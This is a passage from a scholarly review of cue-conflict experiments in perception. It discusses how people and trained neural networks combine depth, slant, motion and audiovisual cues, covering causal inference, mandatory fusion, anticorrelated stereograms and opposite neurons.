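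Even a gain in precision might have another explanation. In the alternative that Kemp and colleagues propose, the vector sum model, adding a cue makes a surface look deeper. Suppose perceived depth increases by k₁ for each unit of real depth with one cue, by k₂ with the other, and by √(k₁² + k₂²) with both. If the same noise affects every judgement, each threshold is proportional to the noise divided by the rate of increase. The thresholds then satisfy

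1/T² = 1/T₁² + 1/T₂²,

which is the same formula as for reliability-weighted averaging. A gain of the predicted size can rule out switching, but it can't show by itself that people weight cues by reliability.

Distortion from single cues doesn't necessarily rule out averaging. Johnston, Cumming and Landy (1994), in *Integration of Stereopsis and Motion Shape Cues*, found that people judged shapes without distortion when they had both disparity and motion, even when each cue alone led to distortion. A simple average would remove the errors only if they happened to cancel.

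Johnston and colleagues suggest that motion helps people scale disparity. The depth indicated by a given disparity grows with the square of the viewing distance, so someone who overestimates the distance by 10% will overestimate the depth by 21%. If motion provides a better estimate of distance, it can correct the depth from disparity before the brain averages the two cues. In that case, people may see depth accurately in ordinary scenes even though each cue fails when isolated in the laboratory.

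A conflict test measures cue weights equally well whether or not they are optimal, so it can measure a weight of 0.7 even when the best weight would have been 0.8. Optimality matters when researchers want to predict weights in new situations. If weights follow reliability exactly, an experimenter can measure single-cue thresholds for a roof across the street and predict the weights there without building a conflict. If weights follow reliability only roughly, the experimenter can predict which way the weights will change but not by how much.

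### Weights that change during the experiment

A long series of conflict trials may also change the weights it is meant to measure. Ernst, Banks and Bülthoff (2000) found that touch can raise the weight of the visual cue that agrees with it. Jacobs and Fine (1999), in *Experience-dependent integration of texture and motion cues to depth*, asked how people acquire their estimates of a cue's reliability.

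In *Depth perception changes following adaptation to cue-dependent invariants*, Peveri, Barban and colleagues (2025) tested whether cue weights can change without feedback about errors. They built surfaces whose texture and disparity indicated different slants, using much the same procedure as Hillis and colleagues. Before and after training, participants adjusted a surface whose cues agreed until its orientation matched that of a surface whose cues conflicted.

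During training, the participants used a joystick to tilt a surface whose texture and disparity cues conflicted. For one group of ten, the joystick turned both cues together, so the discrepancy between them stayed constant. For two other groups of ten, it turned only texture or only disparity. Only the first group's weights changed significantly, in favour of one cue. Peveri and colleagues conclude that people can adapt to a constant relation between cues, even an unnatural one, when they actively control the surface.

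With so few people in each group, the lack of a significant change in the other two is weak evidence that their weights stayed the same. The conflicts were also much larger than those Landy and colleagues recommend. The cues indicated slants that differed by 30 degrees, and in half of the test surfaces they also indicated directions of slope that differed by 45 degrees. Peveri and colleagues chose these values because earlier studies had typically found averaging in that range, but they acknowledge that the size of conflict at which people stop averaging and rely on one cue varies between people and stimuli. The results may not apply to conflicts too small for people to notice.

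They do suggest a risk for experiments in which people handle an object while the discrepancy always has the same size and direction. Ernst and Banks reduced this risk by giving no feedback and by presenting conflicts of different sizes in random order, with vision indicating the larger height in some trials and touch in others. An experimenter can check whether the weights still changed by comparing those from the first and last trials.

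The pitch experiment raises a different concern, because the training created the cue. After only 336 training trials, people gave weight to a sound previously unrelated to the distance of the squares, and they adjusted the weights when disparity became noisier. Reversing the learned relation between sound and distance also made their judgements less precise. A conflict test can thus show a weight for a cue that the observer has never used outside the laboratory, particularly after practice with feedback.

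## Large conflicts and the decision to keep cues apart

Small conflicts don't seem to change cue weights, but researchers found that larger ones did. The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which people judged the slant of ellipses.

### Ellipses that look like slanted circles

People tend to see an ellipse as a circle slanted away from them. A circle slanted by 35 degrees casts an image about 0.82 times as high as it is wide, because cos 35° ≈ 0.82. An ellipse at the same slant with a height-to-width ratio *a* below 1 casts a flatter image, and someone who takes it for a circle will infer a slant of arccos(*a* × cos 35°). For *a* = 0.9 that is 42.5 degrees, or 7.5 degrees more than disparity indicates. An experimenter can therefore set the size of the conflict by changing the ellipse's shape.

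Knill (2007), in *Robust cue integration*, showed stereoscopic ellipses filled with random dots to sixteen students. Disparity indicated a slant of 35 degrees for eight of them and 55 degrees for the rest. The students turned a line until it seemed perpendicular to the surface. Knill mixed in many real circles, which let him convert each setting into the slant of a circle that would have looked the same. If that slant is s, and the slant inferred by taking the ellipse for a circle is c, then with disparity at 35 degrees

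weight of shape = (s − 35)/(c − 35).

The weight given to shape was highest for ellipses that were nearly circular and fell as the conflict grew, whereas fixed weights would have given the same value for every ellipse. When shape indicated a much steeper slant than disparity, the weight levelled off above zero, so the students were still using shape to some extent.

A narrower image might be a less reliable cue. Knill tested this by comparing two displays. An ellipse with a = 0.6, slanted at 35 degrees, casts an image 0.49 times as high as it is wide. For an ellipse with a = 0.9, slanted at 55 degrees, the ratio is 0.52. The images have nearly the same shape, and both look like a circle slanted at about 60 degrees. But the conflict with disparity was 26 degrees in the first display and only 4 degrees in the second. The average weight of shape was 0.15 in the first and 0.41 in the second.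 Reliability can't explain this, since disparity is more reliable at the steeper slant, which should have reduced the weight of shape in the second display. Different students saw the two displays, but the difference between the weights is several times larger than their standard errors of 0.025 and 0.057.

### Long tails instead of a veto

One explanation is that the brain checks whether two cues disagree too much and, if so, discards one. Knill proposed another that needs no such check. Most ellipses people encounter are circles, but some are not. The image indicates the slant precisely if the figure is a circle, but gives little information about slant if the figure could be any ellipse. The curve showing how well each slant fits the image therefore combines a narrow peak for circles with a low, broad curve for other ellipses, which gives it long tails.

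An example with illustrative numbers, which are not Knill's, shows the effect. The disparity cue has a standard deviation of 3 degrees. The shape cue has a standard deviation of 4 degrees for circles and 20 degrees for other ellipses, and 90% of figures are circles. The observer multiplies the curves for the two cues, as in ordinary averaging, and takes the mean of the result.

| Conflict | Probability that the figure is a circle | Weight of shape | Shift away from the slant indicated by disparity |
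|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 96% | 0.35 | 1.7° |
| 10° | 85% | 0.31 | 3.1° |
| 15° | 35% | 0.14 | 2.1° |
| 20° | 2% | 0.03 | 0.6° |

When the conflict is small, the narrow peak of the shape curve dominates and the observer averages the cues. When it is large, the disparity curve overlaps only the tail of the shape curve, which is almost flat and so hardly moves the estimate. The observer multiplies the curves in the same way every time, but the weight on shape falls smoothly to a small value above zero as the conflict grows. Knill fitted a model of this kind to the students' settings, and it matched them well with plausible amounts of sensory noise.

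Girshick and Banks (2009), in *Probabilistic combination of slant information*, studied conflicts between texture and disparity as cues to slant. At small conflicts, perceived slant was a weighted average of the two, but at large conflicts people relied on one cue alone. Girshick and Banks explained both results with probability distributions that have heavier tails than a bell curve. Rideaux and Welchman (2018), in *Proscription supports robust perceptual integration by suppression in human visual cortex*, describe how precision changed in the same data. With no conflict, people were more precise than with either cue alone. As the conflict grew, their precision fell below that of the better cue, then recovered to match it.

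Rideaux and Welchman found a similar drop in performance in their own experiment, where people were about twice as sensitive to slant from texture as to slant from disparity. When the cues conflicted, people discriminated slants less well than with texture alone, though better than with disparity alone. They would have done better by ignoring disparity, but apparently couldn't ignore it completely.

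When two cues conflict strongly, perception does not always follow the more reliable one, as Goutcher, Murray and Benz (2022) note in *Image statistics determine the integration of visual cues to motion-in-depth* when they discuss Girshick and Banks's results. Heavy tails could explain this. If a cue is usually precise but occasionally very wrong, its error distribution has a narrow peak and long tails, so the cue can have more weight in small conflicts and still be overridden in large ones.

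An observer can't tell from two conflicting cues alone which one is wrong, but a third cue can help. In *Statistical robustness in a three-cue environment*, Levitan and Banks had people locate a stimulus using three cues, each from a different sense. When all three roughly agreed, people averaged them, weighting each by its reliability. When two agreed and the third was far off, people gave the third much less weight. Ordinary scenes often supply a third cue, so a cue that people discount in a sparse laboratory display might keep its weight in a room where other cues support it.

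### One source or two

Knill's ellipses always had a single surface, and the question was what shape it had. A sight and a sound, however, may come from one object or from two. A ventriloquist's voice seems to come from the puppet because the audience attributes the voice and the moving mouth to the same source. If the puppet were across the theatre from the ventriloquist, the illusion would probably fail.

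Causal inference means judging whether two signals come from one source before deciding whether to combine them. *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception* (Körding, Beierholm and colleagues, 2007) describes how an ideal observer would do this. The observer sees a flash at position x_V and hears a sound at position x_A, both measured in degrees from straight ahead. The two measurements have independent noise, with standard deviations σ_V and σ_A. The observer expects sources to lie near the centre, with a spread of σ_P, and starts with a probability p that the flash and sound have one source.

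On the first hypothesis, there is one source, so the two measurements differ only because of noise. On the second, there are two sources at unrelated positions. If L₁ and L₂ are the probabilities of the measurements on the two hypotheses (strictly, probability densities), Bayes' rule gives

P(one source) = pL₁ / (pL₁ + (1 − p)L₂).

To find L₁, let D = σ_V²σ_A² + σ_V²σ_P² + σ_A²σ_P². For bell curves centred on zero,

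L₁ = exp{ −[(x_V − x_A)²σ_P² + x_V²σ_A² + x_A²σ_V²] / 2D } / (2π√D),

while L₂ is the product of two separate bell curves, one for each measurement:

L₂ = exp{ −x_V²/2(σ_V² + σ_P²) − x_A²/2(σ_A² + σ_P²) } / (2π√[(σ_V² + σ_P²)(σ_A² + σ_P²)]).

The gap between the signals, x_V − x_A, appears only in L₁. A large gap makes the first hypothesis improbable because, under that hypothesis, at least one measurement must have a large error.

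The observer then estimates the position of the sound on each hypothesis. With one source, the estimate is the reliability-weighted average of flash, sound and the expectation that sources are central. With two, the flash is irrelevant, and the estimate depends only on the sound and that expectation. The final estimate, which has the smallest expected squared error, is

P(one source) × (estimate for one source) + P(two sources) × (estimate for two sources).

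For example, let σ_V be 2 degrees, σ_A 4 degrees and σ_P 10 degrees, with p = 0.5. If the signals are g degrees apart, with the flash at g/2 and the sound at −g/2, the formulas reduce to L₁/L₂ = 2.42 × exp(−0.0232g²). The table shows three values of g.

| Gap between signals | Probability of one source | Estimated position of sound if one source | If two sources | Final estimate | Shift towards the flash, as a share of the gap |
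|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2° | 0.69 | 0.6° | −0.9° | 0.1° | 50% |
| 10° | 0.19 | 2.9° | −4.3° | −2.9° | 14% |
| 20° | 0.0002 | 5.8° | −8.6° | −8.6° | 0.02% |

Even with no gap, the probability of one source is only 0.71, because two separate sources can happen to lie close together. The probability also depends strongly on the observer's starting assumption. If the observer starts out 95% sure that there is one source, the probability at a gap of 10 degrees is 0.82 instead of 0.19, but at 20 degrees it is still only 0.004.

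Körding and colleagues tested the model on nineteen students, who saw a brief patch of stripes and heard a burst of noise at the same moment. Each came from one of five positions between 10 degrees left and 10 degrees right of centre, and the students pressed buttons to report both positions. The stripes influenced where the students heard the noise, but less so when the two were further apart. With four adjustable parameters, the model accounted for 97% of the variance in 250 response frequencies. When the researchers fitted it to half the data and tested it on the other half, it accounted for 96%. A model that always combined the signals fitted far worse, and one that never combined them also fitted less well.

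The best-fitting starting probability that the two signals came from one source was only 0.28. In ordinary life, people may expect a simultaneous flash and bang to belong together more often than that. The experimenters chose the two positions independently, so the signals coincided in only about one trial in five, and the students may have learned to expect disagreement. If so, the experiment made the students less inclined to combine the signals, which was the tendency it was measuring.

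The model also explained an odd result from an earlier experiment, in which people pointed to a sound and reported whether it and a light had one cause. When people reported two causes, they pointed slightly too far from the light, as if it repelled the sound. Körding and colleagues attribute this to selection. Suppose the sound is straight ahead and the light is 5 degrees to the right. When sensory noise makes the sound seem further right, people tend to report one cause. The trials on which they report two are mostly those when noise made the sound seem further left, so on average they point to the left on those trials. Sorting trials by whether people noticed a conflict can therefore create an apparent effect of the conflict.

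Researchers have since applied causal inference to several other illusions. *Crossmodal interaction of flashes and beeps across time and number* lists the sound-induced flash illusion, in which extra beeps make people see extra flashes, and the rubber hand illusion, in which people come to feel that a fake hand is their own. A recent review, *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration*, concludes that people shift gradually from combining signals to separating them, often combining them partially in between.

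### Cues that adults cannot keep apart

The students in Körding's experiment could report different positions for a flash and a sound on the same trial, so they still had separate estimates after combining the signals. When both cues are visual, the separate estimates may be lost. Suppose an observer gives disparity and texture equal weight. One surface has a slant of 40 degrees according to disparity and 50 according to texture, and another has a slant of 45 degrees according to both. The average is 45 degrees for each surface, so if the observer keeps only the average, the two will look equally slanted, even though someone with access to either cue could tell them apart.

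This loss is called mandatory fusion. In 2002, Hillis, Ernst, Banks and Landy reported that it occurs between disparity and texture but not between vision and touch. This makes sense because two visual cues at the same place nearly always come from one surface, whereas a hand may touch one object while the eyes look at another.

Bedford, Pellicano and colleagues (2015), in *Flexible integration of visual cues in adolescents with autism spectrum disorder*, tested for fusion with pairs of discs. One disc had a slant of 45 degrees. The other had the same slant on half the trials and differed by 12.5 degrees on the rest, and participants said whether the slants were the same or different. In the congruent condition, texture and disparity both indicated a steeper slant. In the conflict condition, texture indicated a slant 12.5 degrees steeper and disparity a slant 12.5 degrees shallower, so averaging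 them would reduce or eliminate the difference.

The researchers measured performance with d′, which is zero for guessing and rises with sensitivity. Fourteen typically developing adolescents scored 1.37 with texture alone and 1.43 with disparity alone, but 2.23 when the cues agreed. In the conflict condition, the discs differed in both cues, but the adolescents scored 0.54, lower than with the same texture difference alone (1.37) or the same disparity difference alone (1.03).

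Bedford and colleagues describe earlier work with the same task, in which adults also did worse when the cues conflicted but six-year-olds did not. The six-year-olds gained nothing when the cues agreed, either, and children did not begin to benefit from having both cues until about age 12. People therefore acquire the ability to fuse cues, perhaps as they learn which cues go together. Before then, a child who can detect a mismatch between two cues may be able to use it to recalibrate them as the body grows.

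Bedford and colleagues also tested sixteen adolescents with autism, who benefited from congruent cues. When the cues conflicted, their score was 0.92, close to their score of 0.96 for disparity alone. The researchers suggest that people with autism may combine cues selectively. But the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, so the data are not enough to conclude that autism changes fusion.

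Differences in noise may explain why the adolescents fused the cues in Bedford's conflict condition, while Knill's students gave shape a weight of only 0.15 in a display with a similar conflict. The cues in Bedford's condition differed by 25 degrees, but the adolescents' estimates were noisier. Their low single-cue scores imply that the difference between the two cues' estimates of one disc had a standard deviation of roughly 11 degrees, so the conflict was only two or three times the noise. The noise levels Knill assumed for his display imply a standard deviation of about 4 degrees, which makes the conflict about six times the noise. These estimates are rough and the stimuli were different, but they suggest that the range over which adults fuse cues depends on how noisy the cues are.

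### How often two cue values occur together

Dividing a conflict by the noise works when two cues estimate the same quantity, but a conflict is harder to measure when each cue depends on several properties of the scene. Goutcher and colleagues studied such a case, the perception of objects moving towards or away from an observer. As an object approaches, its image grows and its disparity changes. Both changes depend on how far away the object started and how far it moved.

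When a small object approaches from distance v by an amount m, its image grows by a factor of about v/(v − m). If the eyes are a distance i apart, the disparity changes by about im/[v(v − m)] radians. The image grows by 11% whether the object moves from 100 to 90 cm away or from 50 to 45 cm away. With eyes 6 cm apart, the disparity changes by 23 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree) in the first case and 46 in the second. If objects start at least 50 cm away and move no more than 10 cm, growth of 11% always comes with a disparity change between those two values. Growth of 11% with no change in disparity can't come from a moving rigid object, but it could come from a balloon being inflated.

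Goutcher and colleagues simulated one million movements of flat squares along the line of sight and counted how often each change in size occurred with each change in disparity. Some combinations were common, some were very rare, and some never occurred.

They then measured when people notice a conflict. Nine people, including the three researchers, saw two checkerboard squares in succession, each moving towards them and back. In one, size and disparity agreed. In the other, the movement indicated by size differed from the movement indicated by disparity in extent, rate or timing. People tend to see such a conflict as a change in the object's physical size, so the participants chose the square whose physical size seemed to change.

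To compare the three kinds of conflict, the researchers calculated how much a real object would have to change in size to produce each one. People noticed out-of-step conflicts at much smaller equivalent size changes than the other two kinds, and noticed differences in extent slightly more easily than differences in rate.

A model that used the frequencies from the simulation accounted for 78% of the variance in people's thresholds for detecting conflicts. At regular points in the movement, it checked how often the current pair of cue values occurs together, and it signalled a conflict if too many of the pairs were rare. A model that instead estimated the movement from each cue and compared the results detected conflicts much better than people could, and it differed from people in which kinds it detected most easily. Models that looked for changes in the estimated size of the object did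 no better than chance.

That figure makes the result look more decisive than it is. The researchers fitted four of the model's parameters to the data, including the frequency below which a pair counts as rare, and did not test the model on conflicts left out of the fitting. Two of the parameters were the amounts of noise in the two cues, and it is somewhat reassuring that their fitted values were close to those from a separate experiment.

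In that experiment, six people compared the speed of two squares, one of which had a small cue conflict. As the squares got larger, people gave more weight to size, as the averaging rule predicts. Goutcher and colleagues couldn't test either cue alone, because a square that grows while its disparity stays fixed is already a large conflict. Instead, they used the rule to work backwards from the combined precision. If the variance of the combined estimate is σ² and disparity has weight w, the variance from disparity alone should be σ²/w. This figure should have stayed constant, since only the size of the squares changed, but it rose. A model that took account of the many movements that could produce each cue value reproduced the rise.

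Their approach suggests that an experimenter could measure how unnatural a conflict is by calculating how often a display's pair of cue values occurs in a specified set of scenes. Like Brunswik's ecological validity, this measure would describe the environment and not the observer. It would put different kinds of conflict on one scale and show that a discrepancy that is ordinary in one part of a scene is almost impossible in another.

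At present, the frequencies come more from geometry than from measurements of nature. The simulation treated all distances, object sizes and movements within its limits as equally likely, and it left out sideways motion. Goutcher and colleagues say that researchers should measure these properties in real scenes.

Rarity alone is also an imperfect measure of conflict, as the earlier flash and sound show. If both signals are 30 degrees to the right, they agree perfectly but are far from where the observer expects sources. Given one source, this pair is about six times less probable than a pair 10 degrees apart and centred on zero. Judged by rarity alone, the agreeing pair would therefore be more unnatural, yet its probability of having one source is 0.99, compared with 0.19 for the other pair. Dividing a pair's probability given one source by its probability given two corrects this, because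 an unusual position lowers both.

### Different processing or one rule

Critics of conflict stimuli say that the brain may process them differently from ordinary scenes. Experiments with large conflicts partly support this criticism, because cue weights measured at one size of conflict don't apply at another. But in the models of Knill and of Körding and colleagues, the observer follows the same rule for every input, and the weights change because that rule is not a simple average.

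Brain imaging gives some support to the second description. Rohe and Noppeney (2015), in *Cortical Hierarchies Perform Bayesian Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, scanned people's brains while they located sights and sounds. Activity in visual and auditory areas reflected separate estimates of location, and activity in a region of the parietal cortex reflected a fused estimate. Only a later region took account of whether the signals had one source. If the brain calculates all of these estimates on every trial, a conflict changes how much each contributes to the final estimate and need not start a new process.

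Goutcher and colleagues' results suggest otherwise. Their participants gave size more weight than disparity when they combined the cues. But when the conflict was large, they saw an object changing its physical size, although the weights might suggest that size would dominate. This suggests that they had stopped assuming that objects stay the same size. Goutcher and colleagues conclude that the decision whether to combine these cues is separate from the process that combines them, and comes first.

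A gradual change in the average response doesn't show that people partially combine the cues on every trial. The average would also change smoothly if people averaged the cues on some trials and dropped one on others, dropping it more often as the conflict grew. Knill acknowledged this, and relied instead on the weight of shape levelling off above zero, because a complete veto would have taken it to zero. Körding and colleagues found that the distribution of responses usually had a single peak, which fits partial combination. But their participants' estimates of the sounds' positions had a standard deviation of about 9 degrees, so two nearby peaks could easily have merged.

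The distinction also depends partly on what counts as a single rule. The toy classifier that ignores cue a whenever the two cues disagree follows a single rule too, if the rule includes the exception, but its responses to conflicts still don't reveal its usual weights. Knill's and Körding's models are more useful because they connect responses to conflicts with responses to cues that agree. They predict how the weights should change from large conflicts to small ones, and an experimenter can test the prediction at each size of conflict.

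If such a model is right, researchers need it to apply results from large conflicts to ordinary scenes. In the worked example, the flash shifts the estimated position of the sound by 14% of the gap when the signals are 10 degrees apart. Someone sure that there was one source would show a shift of 72%, so an experimenter who applied the 14% figure to a person watching a speaker's lips could be wrong by a factor of five. Using a smaller conflict only partly solves the problem. As the gap approaches zero, the shift approaches 51%, because the observer still thinks there may be two sources. The experimenter would need to use gaps of several sizes to estimate the noise and the starting probability, then replace that probability with one suited to ordinary scenes. As Körding and colleagues point out, weights alone do not fully describe an observer who performs causal inference.

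If large conflicts instead trigger a separate process, this calculation is unreliable, and experimenters can learn about congruent scenes only from conflicts within the range of ordinary noise. Either way, they have reason to test several sizes of conflict and to check the resulting model against how precisely people judge congruent stimuli, though such a check would not prove the model right. Causal inference, like the averaging rule, assumes that the observer has information about how reliable each cue is, which Kemp and colleagues dispute for texture and disparity.

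## Neurons that respond to mismatched signals

Physiologists have found many neurons that respond best to mismatched signals, including combinations that no single object could produce. Andrew Welchman and his colleagues argue that such neurons also help with ordinary perception. If they are right, an impossible stimulus can reveal a mechanism that works all the time but is hard to notice when cues agree. If large conflicts instead started a separate process, the neurons responsible should do little while cues agree.

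### Light dots paired with dark ones

A random-dot stereogram shows each eye a field of light and dark dots. The two fields are the same except that the experimenter shifts one region sideways in one of them, so disparity is the only cue to that region's depth. In an anticorrelated stereogram, the experimenter also reverses the contrast for one eye, which pairs light dots with dark ones. Jenny Read wanted to show this impossible pattern to praying mantises.

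People usually see no depth in anticorrelated random dot stereograms. Hibbard, Scott-Brown and colleagues (2014), in *Depth Perception Not Found in Human Observers*, report this for both static and changing dots. But the layout can matter, as Hibbard and Asher (2022) found in *Robust natural depth for anticorrelated random dot stereogram for edge stimuli*. Their participants saw depth in the normal direction at a horizontal edge, but weak, reversed depth in a circle surrounded by a ring.

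Neurons in V1 respond to binocular disparity even when it produces no perception of depth, according to Cumming and Parker's *Responses of primary visual cortical neurons to binocular disparity without depth perception* (1997). Reversing the contrast in one eye tends to invert a neuron's responses, so the disparity that excited it most now excites it least. The dip in response at that disparity is also shallower than the original peak.

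The standard model of these neurons, called the energy model, explains the dip but not its depth. A unit in the model adds the weighted sums L and R from the two eyes and squares the total:

(L + R)² = L² + R² + 2LR.

Suppose L and R each have a mean of zero and a variance of 1 across many dot patterns. At the unit's preferred disparity the two eyes' patches match, so L = R and the average response is 4. At a very different disparity L and R are unrelated, so 2LR averages zero and the average response is at its baseline of 2. If the experimenter reverses the contrast at the preferred disparity, L = −R and the response is 0. The model therefore predicts a dip of 2 below the baseline, as large as the original peak above it.

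*Responses to interocular disparity correlation in the human cerebral cortex* notes that responses to reversed contrast become rarer in later visual areas. *Stereopsis without correspondence* (Read, 2023) describes them as nearly abolished in the inferotemporal cortex, a late visual area. The traditional interpretation is that V1 neurons respond to false matches between the eyes, and later areas discard these matches.

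### A network trained to judge depth

Goncalves and Welchman (2017), in *"What Not" Detectors Help the Brain See in Depth*, propose that responses to mismatched signals are useful. They start from the finding that many V1 neurons have receptive fields of different shapes in the two eyes, and so respond best to pairs of images that could not come from a single feature. This is puzzling because the obvious way to detect disparity is with a neuron whose receptive field has the same shape in both eyes but a different position.

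The researchers trained a small neural network to judge whether patches of a scene were near or far. They made 32,300 stereoscopic pairs from 100 photographs by shifting each pixel according to its measured depth. The network had 28 filters, each with a receptive field in both eyes, and two output units. It classified 99% of new images correctly. Only 3 of the 28 filters had receptive fields that differed between the eyes purely in position.

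The researchers then tested the network on random-dot stereograms, which were not in its training data. It classified 99.93% of normal ones correctly but only 8.83% of anticorrelated ones. Guessing would give 50%, so its answers for anticorrelated ones were nearly always the reverse of the true depth. Its output units also had upside-down, shallower responses like those of V1 neurons, although the researchers had not trained it to reproduce them.

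Goncalves and Welchman could trace the cause because they could inspect every connection in the network. Some filters excite an output unit and others suppress it. Reversing the contrast barely changed the activity of the excitatory filters but greatly increased that of the suppressive ones. The added suppression turned the peak in the unit's response into a dip, which the remaining excitation kept shallow. Goncalves and Welchman call this use of evidence against an interpretation "proscription".

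They summarise the network's method in a formula for the evidence in favour of a disparity δ:

log L(δ) = r₁c₁(δ) + r₂c₂(δ) + …

Here L(δ) is the likelihood of disparity δ, r is a filter's activity, and c(δ) is the correlation between its left and right receptive fields when one is shifted by δ. If a filter has an activity of 10, and c is 0.5 for a near disparity and −0.5 for a far one, it adds 5 to the score for near and subtracts 5 from the score for far. The weights the network learned had a correlation of 0.89 with the weights this rule gives.

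The formula makes sense for ordinary scenes because most comparisons between the two eyes' images are mismatches. When a white twig stands in front of dark leaves, only one disparity lines up its two images. At most other disparities, the white twig in one image falls on dark leaves in the other. No real scene could produce a whole anticorrelated stereogram, but the same light-dark pairings occur at wrong disparities whenever someone looks at a scene with both eyes.

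The network also resembled normal human depth perception in two other ways. People judge depth better when a stereogram mixes light and dark dots than when its dots are all light or all dark, and the network showed a very similar benefit. Mixed dots provide more light-dark mismatches at the wrong disparities. The second similarity involves nearby objects, which usually hide a strip of background from one eye, so the strip has no match in that eye's image. People can still use such strips to judge depth, and the network also inferred the correct depth order at the objects' edges.

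Removing filters from the network supported the same explanation. Accuracy on random-dot stereograms stayed at 99.97% after the removal of the seven filters whose receptive fields had the most similar shapes in the two eyes, whereas removing seven at random usually reduced it considerably. The network thus depended mainly on filters that respond best to mismatched features.

But the network was trained on one task with one set of images, and its filters all responded best to vertical patterns, whereas different V1 neurons respond best to different orientations. It also signaled reversed depth where people usually see none, so it is a better model of V1 than of what people perceive.

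The V1 responses also have simpler explanations. The energy model already produces the dip, and another nonlinear step can make it shallower. In the example above, if L and R follow bell curves, squaring the output again gives average responses of 48, 12 and 0. The peak is then 36 above the baseline, while the dip is only 12 below it.

In a half-matched stereogram, half the dots have the same contrast in both eyes and half have reversed contrast. Their effects cancel in the energy model, yet people see depth. *A Single Mechanism Can Account for Human Perception of Depth* (Henriksen, Cumming and Read, 2016) proposes an explanation that adds a similar nonlinear step to the model's output. With the extra squaring, patches that happen to contain more matching dots raise the average more than the other patches lower it. *Neurons in Striate Cortex Signal Disparity in Half-Matched Random-Dot Stereograms*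 reports that V1 neurons in monkeys do signal disparity in these displays. So although the network shows that a system that uses mismatches as evidence can produce the odd responses to reversed contrast, those responses alone don't show that the brain uses mismatches this way.

### Neurons that prefer opposite headings

Vision and balance both provide information about movement. As a person walks forward, the image on the retina flows outwards and the vestibular organs of the inner ear respond to the head's acceleration. In macaques, many neurons in the dorsal medial superior temporal area (MSTd) respond to both cues. Some, called congruent neurons, prefer the same heading from each cue. Others, called opposite neurons, might prefer leftward movement when tested with visual cues and rightward movement when tested with vestibular cues.

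In 2008, Gu, Angelaki and DeAngelis reported recordings made from MSTd while trained monkeys judged their heading. When the two cues agreed, congruent neurons distinguished headings more finely than with one cue, but opposite neurons distinguished them less finely. The activity of congruent neurons was also more closely related to the monkeys' decisions. It was unclear what the opposite neurons contributed.

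In *How multisensory neurons solve causal inference*, Rideaux, Storrs and colleagues (2021) used another trained network to look for an answer. Their example is a passenger who sees the neighbouring train move and wrongly feels that their own train is moving. To avoid this mistake, the passenger has to distinguish self-motion from scene motion.

The network received short films made by moving photographs, together with a noisy simulated vestibular signal. For each direction of movement, it had to output the average of the visual and vestibular velocities, which represented self-motion in a stable scene, and the difference between them, which represented scene motion. It also had to classify whether the two velocities had a single cause. A pair counted as having one cause if its velocities differed by less than the median difference. The network classified about 85% of pairs correctly, compared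 with 50% for guessing.

A layer of 64 units combined the visual and vestibular signals. After training, most of these units preferred either similar directions in the two signals (congruent units) or opposite directions (opposite units), much as MSTd neurons do. The network tended to attribute the signals to one event when congruent units were more active and to two when opposite units were. Congruent units contributed most to the estimates of self-motion, and opposite units to those of scene motion. Each type could partly substitute for the other, but the resulting estimates were too small.

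Having both types is useful because their responses together determine both the visual velocity v and the vestibular velocity u. Suppose a simplified congruent unit responds with v + u and an opposite unit with v − u. Then v is half the sum of the two responses, and u is half their difference. If the passenger's own train moves at a speed of 3, then v = u = 3 and the responses are 6 and 0. If only the next train moves, v = 3, u = 0, and both responses are 3. The congruent unit would also respond with 3 if both velocities were 1.5, but the opposite unit would then respond with 0.

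Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Complementary congruent and opposite neurons achieve concurrent multisensory integration and segregation*, built a different model on this idea. Congruent neurons combine the cues, while opposite neurons compute the difference between them, so the brain can check whether combining them was justified and recover the separate estimates if necessary. If the brain works like this, opposite neurons compute a difference even when the cues don't conflict, because noise makes the two estimates differ slightly in a stable scene too.

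The arithmetic also weakens the evidence from the trained network. Rideaux and colleagues required it to report the difference between the velocities, and units that subtract one velocity from the other are an obvious way to do that. The appearance of these units shows that they suit this task, but not that MSTd performs it. *Unveiling Dynamic System Strategies for Multisensory Processing* describes a model in which both types can instead arise from the balance between the strengths of a neuron's visual and vestibular inputs. The trained network also dealt only with motion of the whole scene, and Rideaux and colleagues left single moving objects to future work.

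The network showed how easily researchers can misread conflict experiments. In a study by Dokka and colleagues, people watched a display that simulated forward movement, with a patch of dots moving sideways. The patch biased their judgements of heading more when they reported one event than when they reported two. The researchers suggested that the decision about events had influenced the judgement of heading. In a similar test with visual and vestibular signals, the network showed the same pattern, although its decisions could not affect its estimates. Noise that happened to bring the vestibular signal closer to the visual one made the network report one event and give a more biased estimate. Körding and colleagues had similarly explained why lights seemed to repel sounds.

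Evidence about what opposite neurons do in real brains is still limited. The 2026 review *Cortical vestibular-visual interactions and cross-modal plasticity* describes a common view that they signal a mismatch between the senses. But another 2026 review, Sun, Chen and Zeng's *Decoding self-motion*, concludes that recordings mainly show how neurons combine cues, weight them and respond to conflict. For self-motion, there is little evidence that neurons represent whether the cues share a cause.

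Opposite neurons may also be less important in other brain areas. The ventral intraparietal area combines the same two cues, but *Functional specializations of the ventral intraparietal area for multisensory heading discrimination* (Chen, Deangelis and Angelaki, 2013) found few neurons there with opposite preferences over the headings relevant to behaviour. Experiments that disable MSTd don't settle what its opposite neurons do, because they affect both types of neuron. According to *Temporal and spatial properties of vestibular signals for perception of self-motion*, disabling MSTd impairs judgements of heading from vision but not from vestibular signals.

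### Suppression when texture and disparity disagree

Rideaux and Welchman applied the idea of proscription to slant. Their model has 37 units that prefer different slants according to texture, 37 that prefer different slants according to disparity, and a combination unit for every pair. The output for a given slant adds up the activity of the combination units whose two preferences average to that slant, after multiplying each by

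weight = cos(2d) − 0.05,

where d is the difference between the unit's two preferred slants. The weight is 0.95 when the preferences are the same, 0.45 when they differ by 30 degrees, and −1.05 when they differ by 90 degrees.

When the cues roughly agree, the most active combination units have positive weights, and the estimate falls between the two cues. When the cues disagree strongly, units with negative weights suppress the slants in between, and the estimate moves back towards the more reliable cue. Girshick and Banks had found this pattern in people. Rideaux and Welchman chose the cosine for this model's weights themselves, whereas the two trained networks learned their weights from experience.

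Rideaux and Welchman tested the model on surfaces with a slant of 50 degrees according to texture and 20 according to disparity. It predicted the precision of people's judgments much better than ordinary averaging did. It predicted the cue weights less well, giving texture a weight of 0.87 when the measured average was 0.53. Rideaux and Welchman suggest that the slant from texture looked shallower than they intended, which would have made the conflict smaller.

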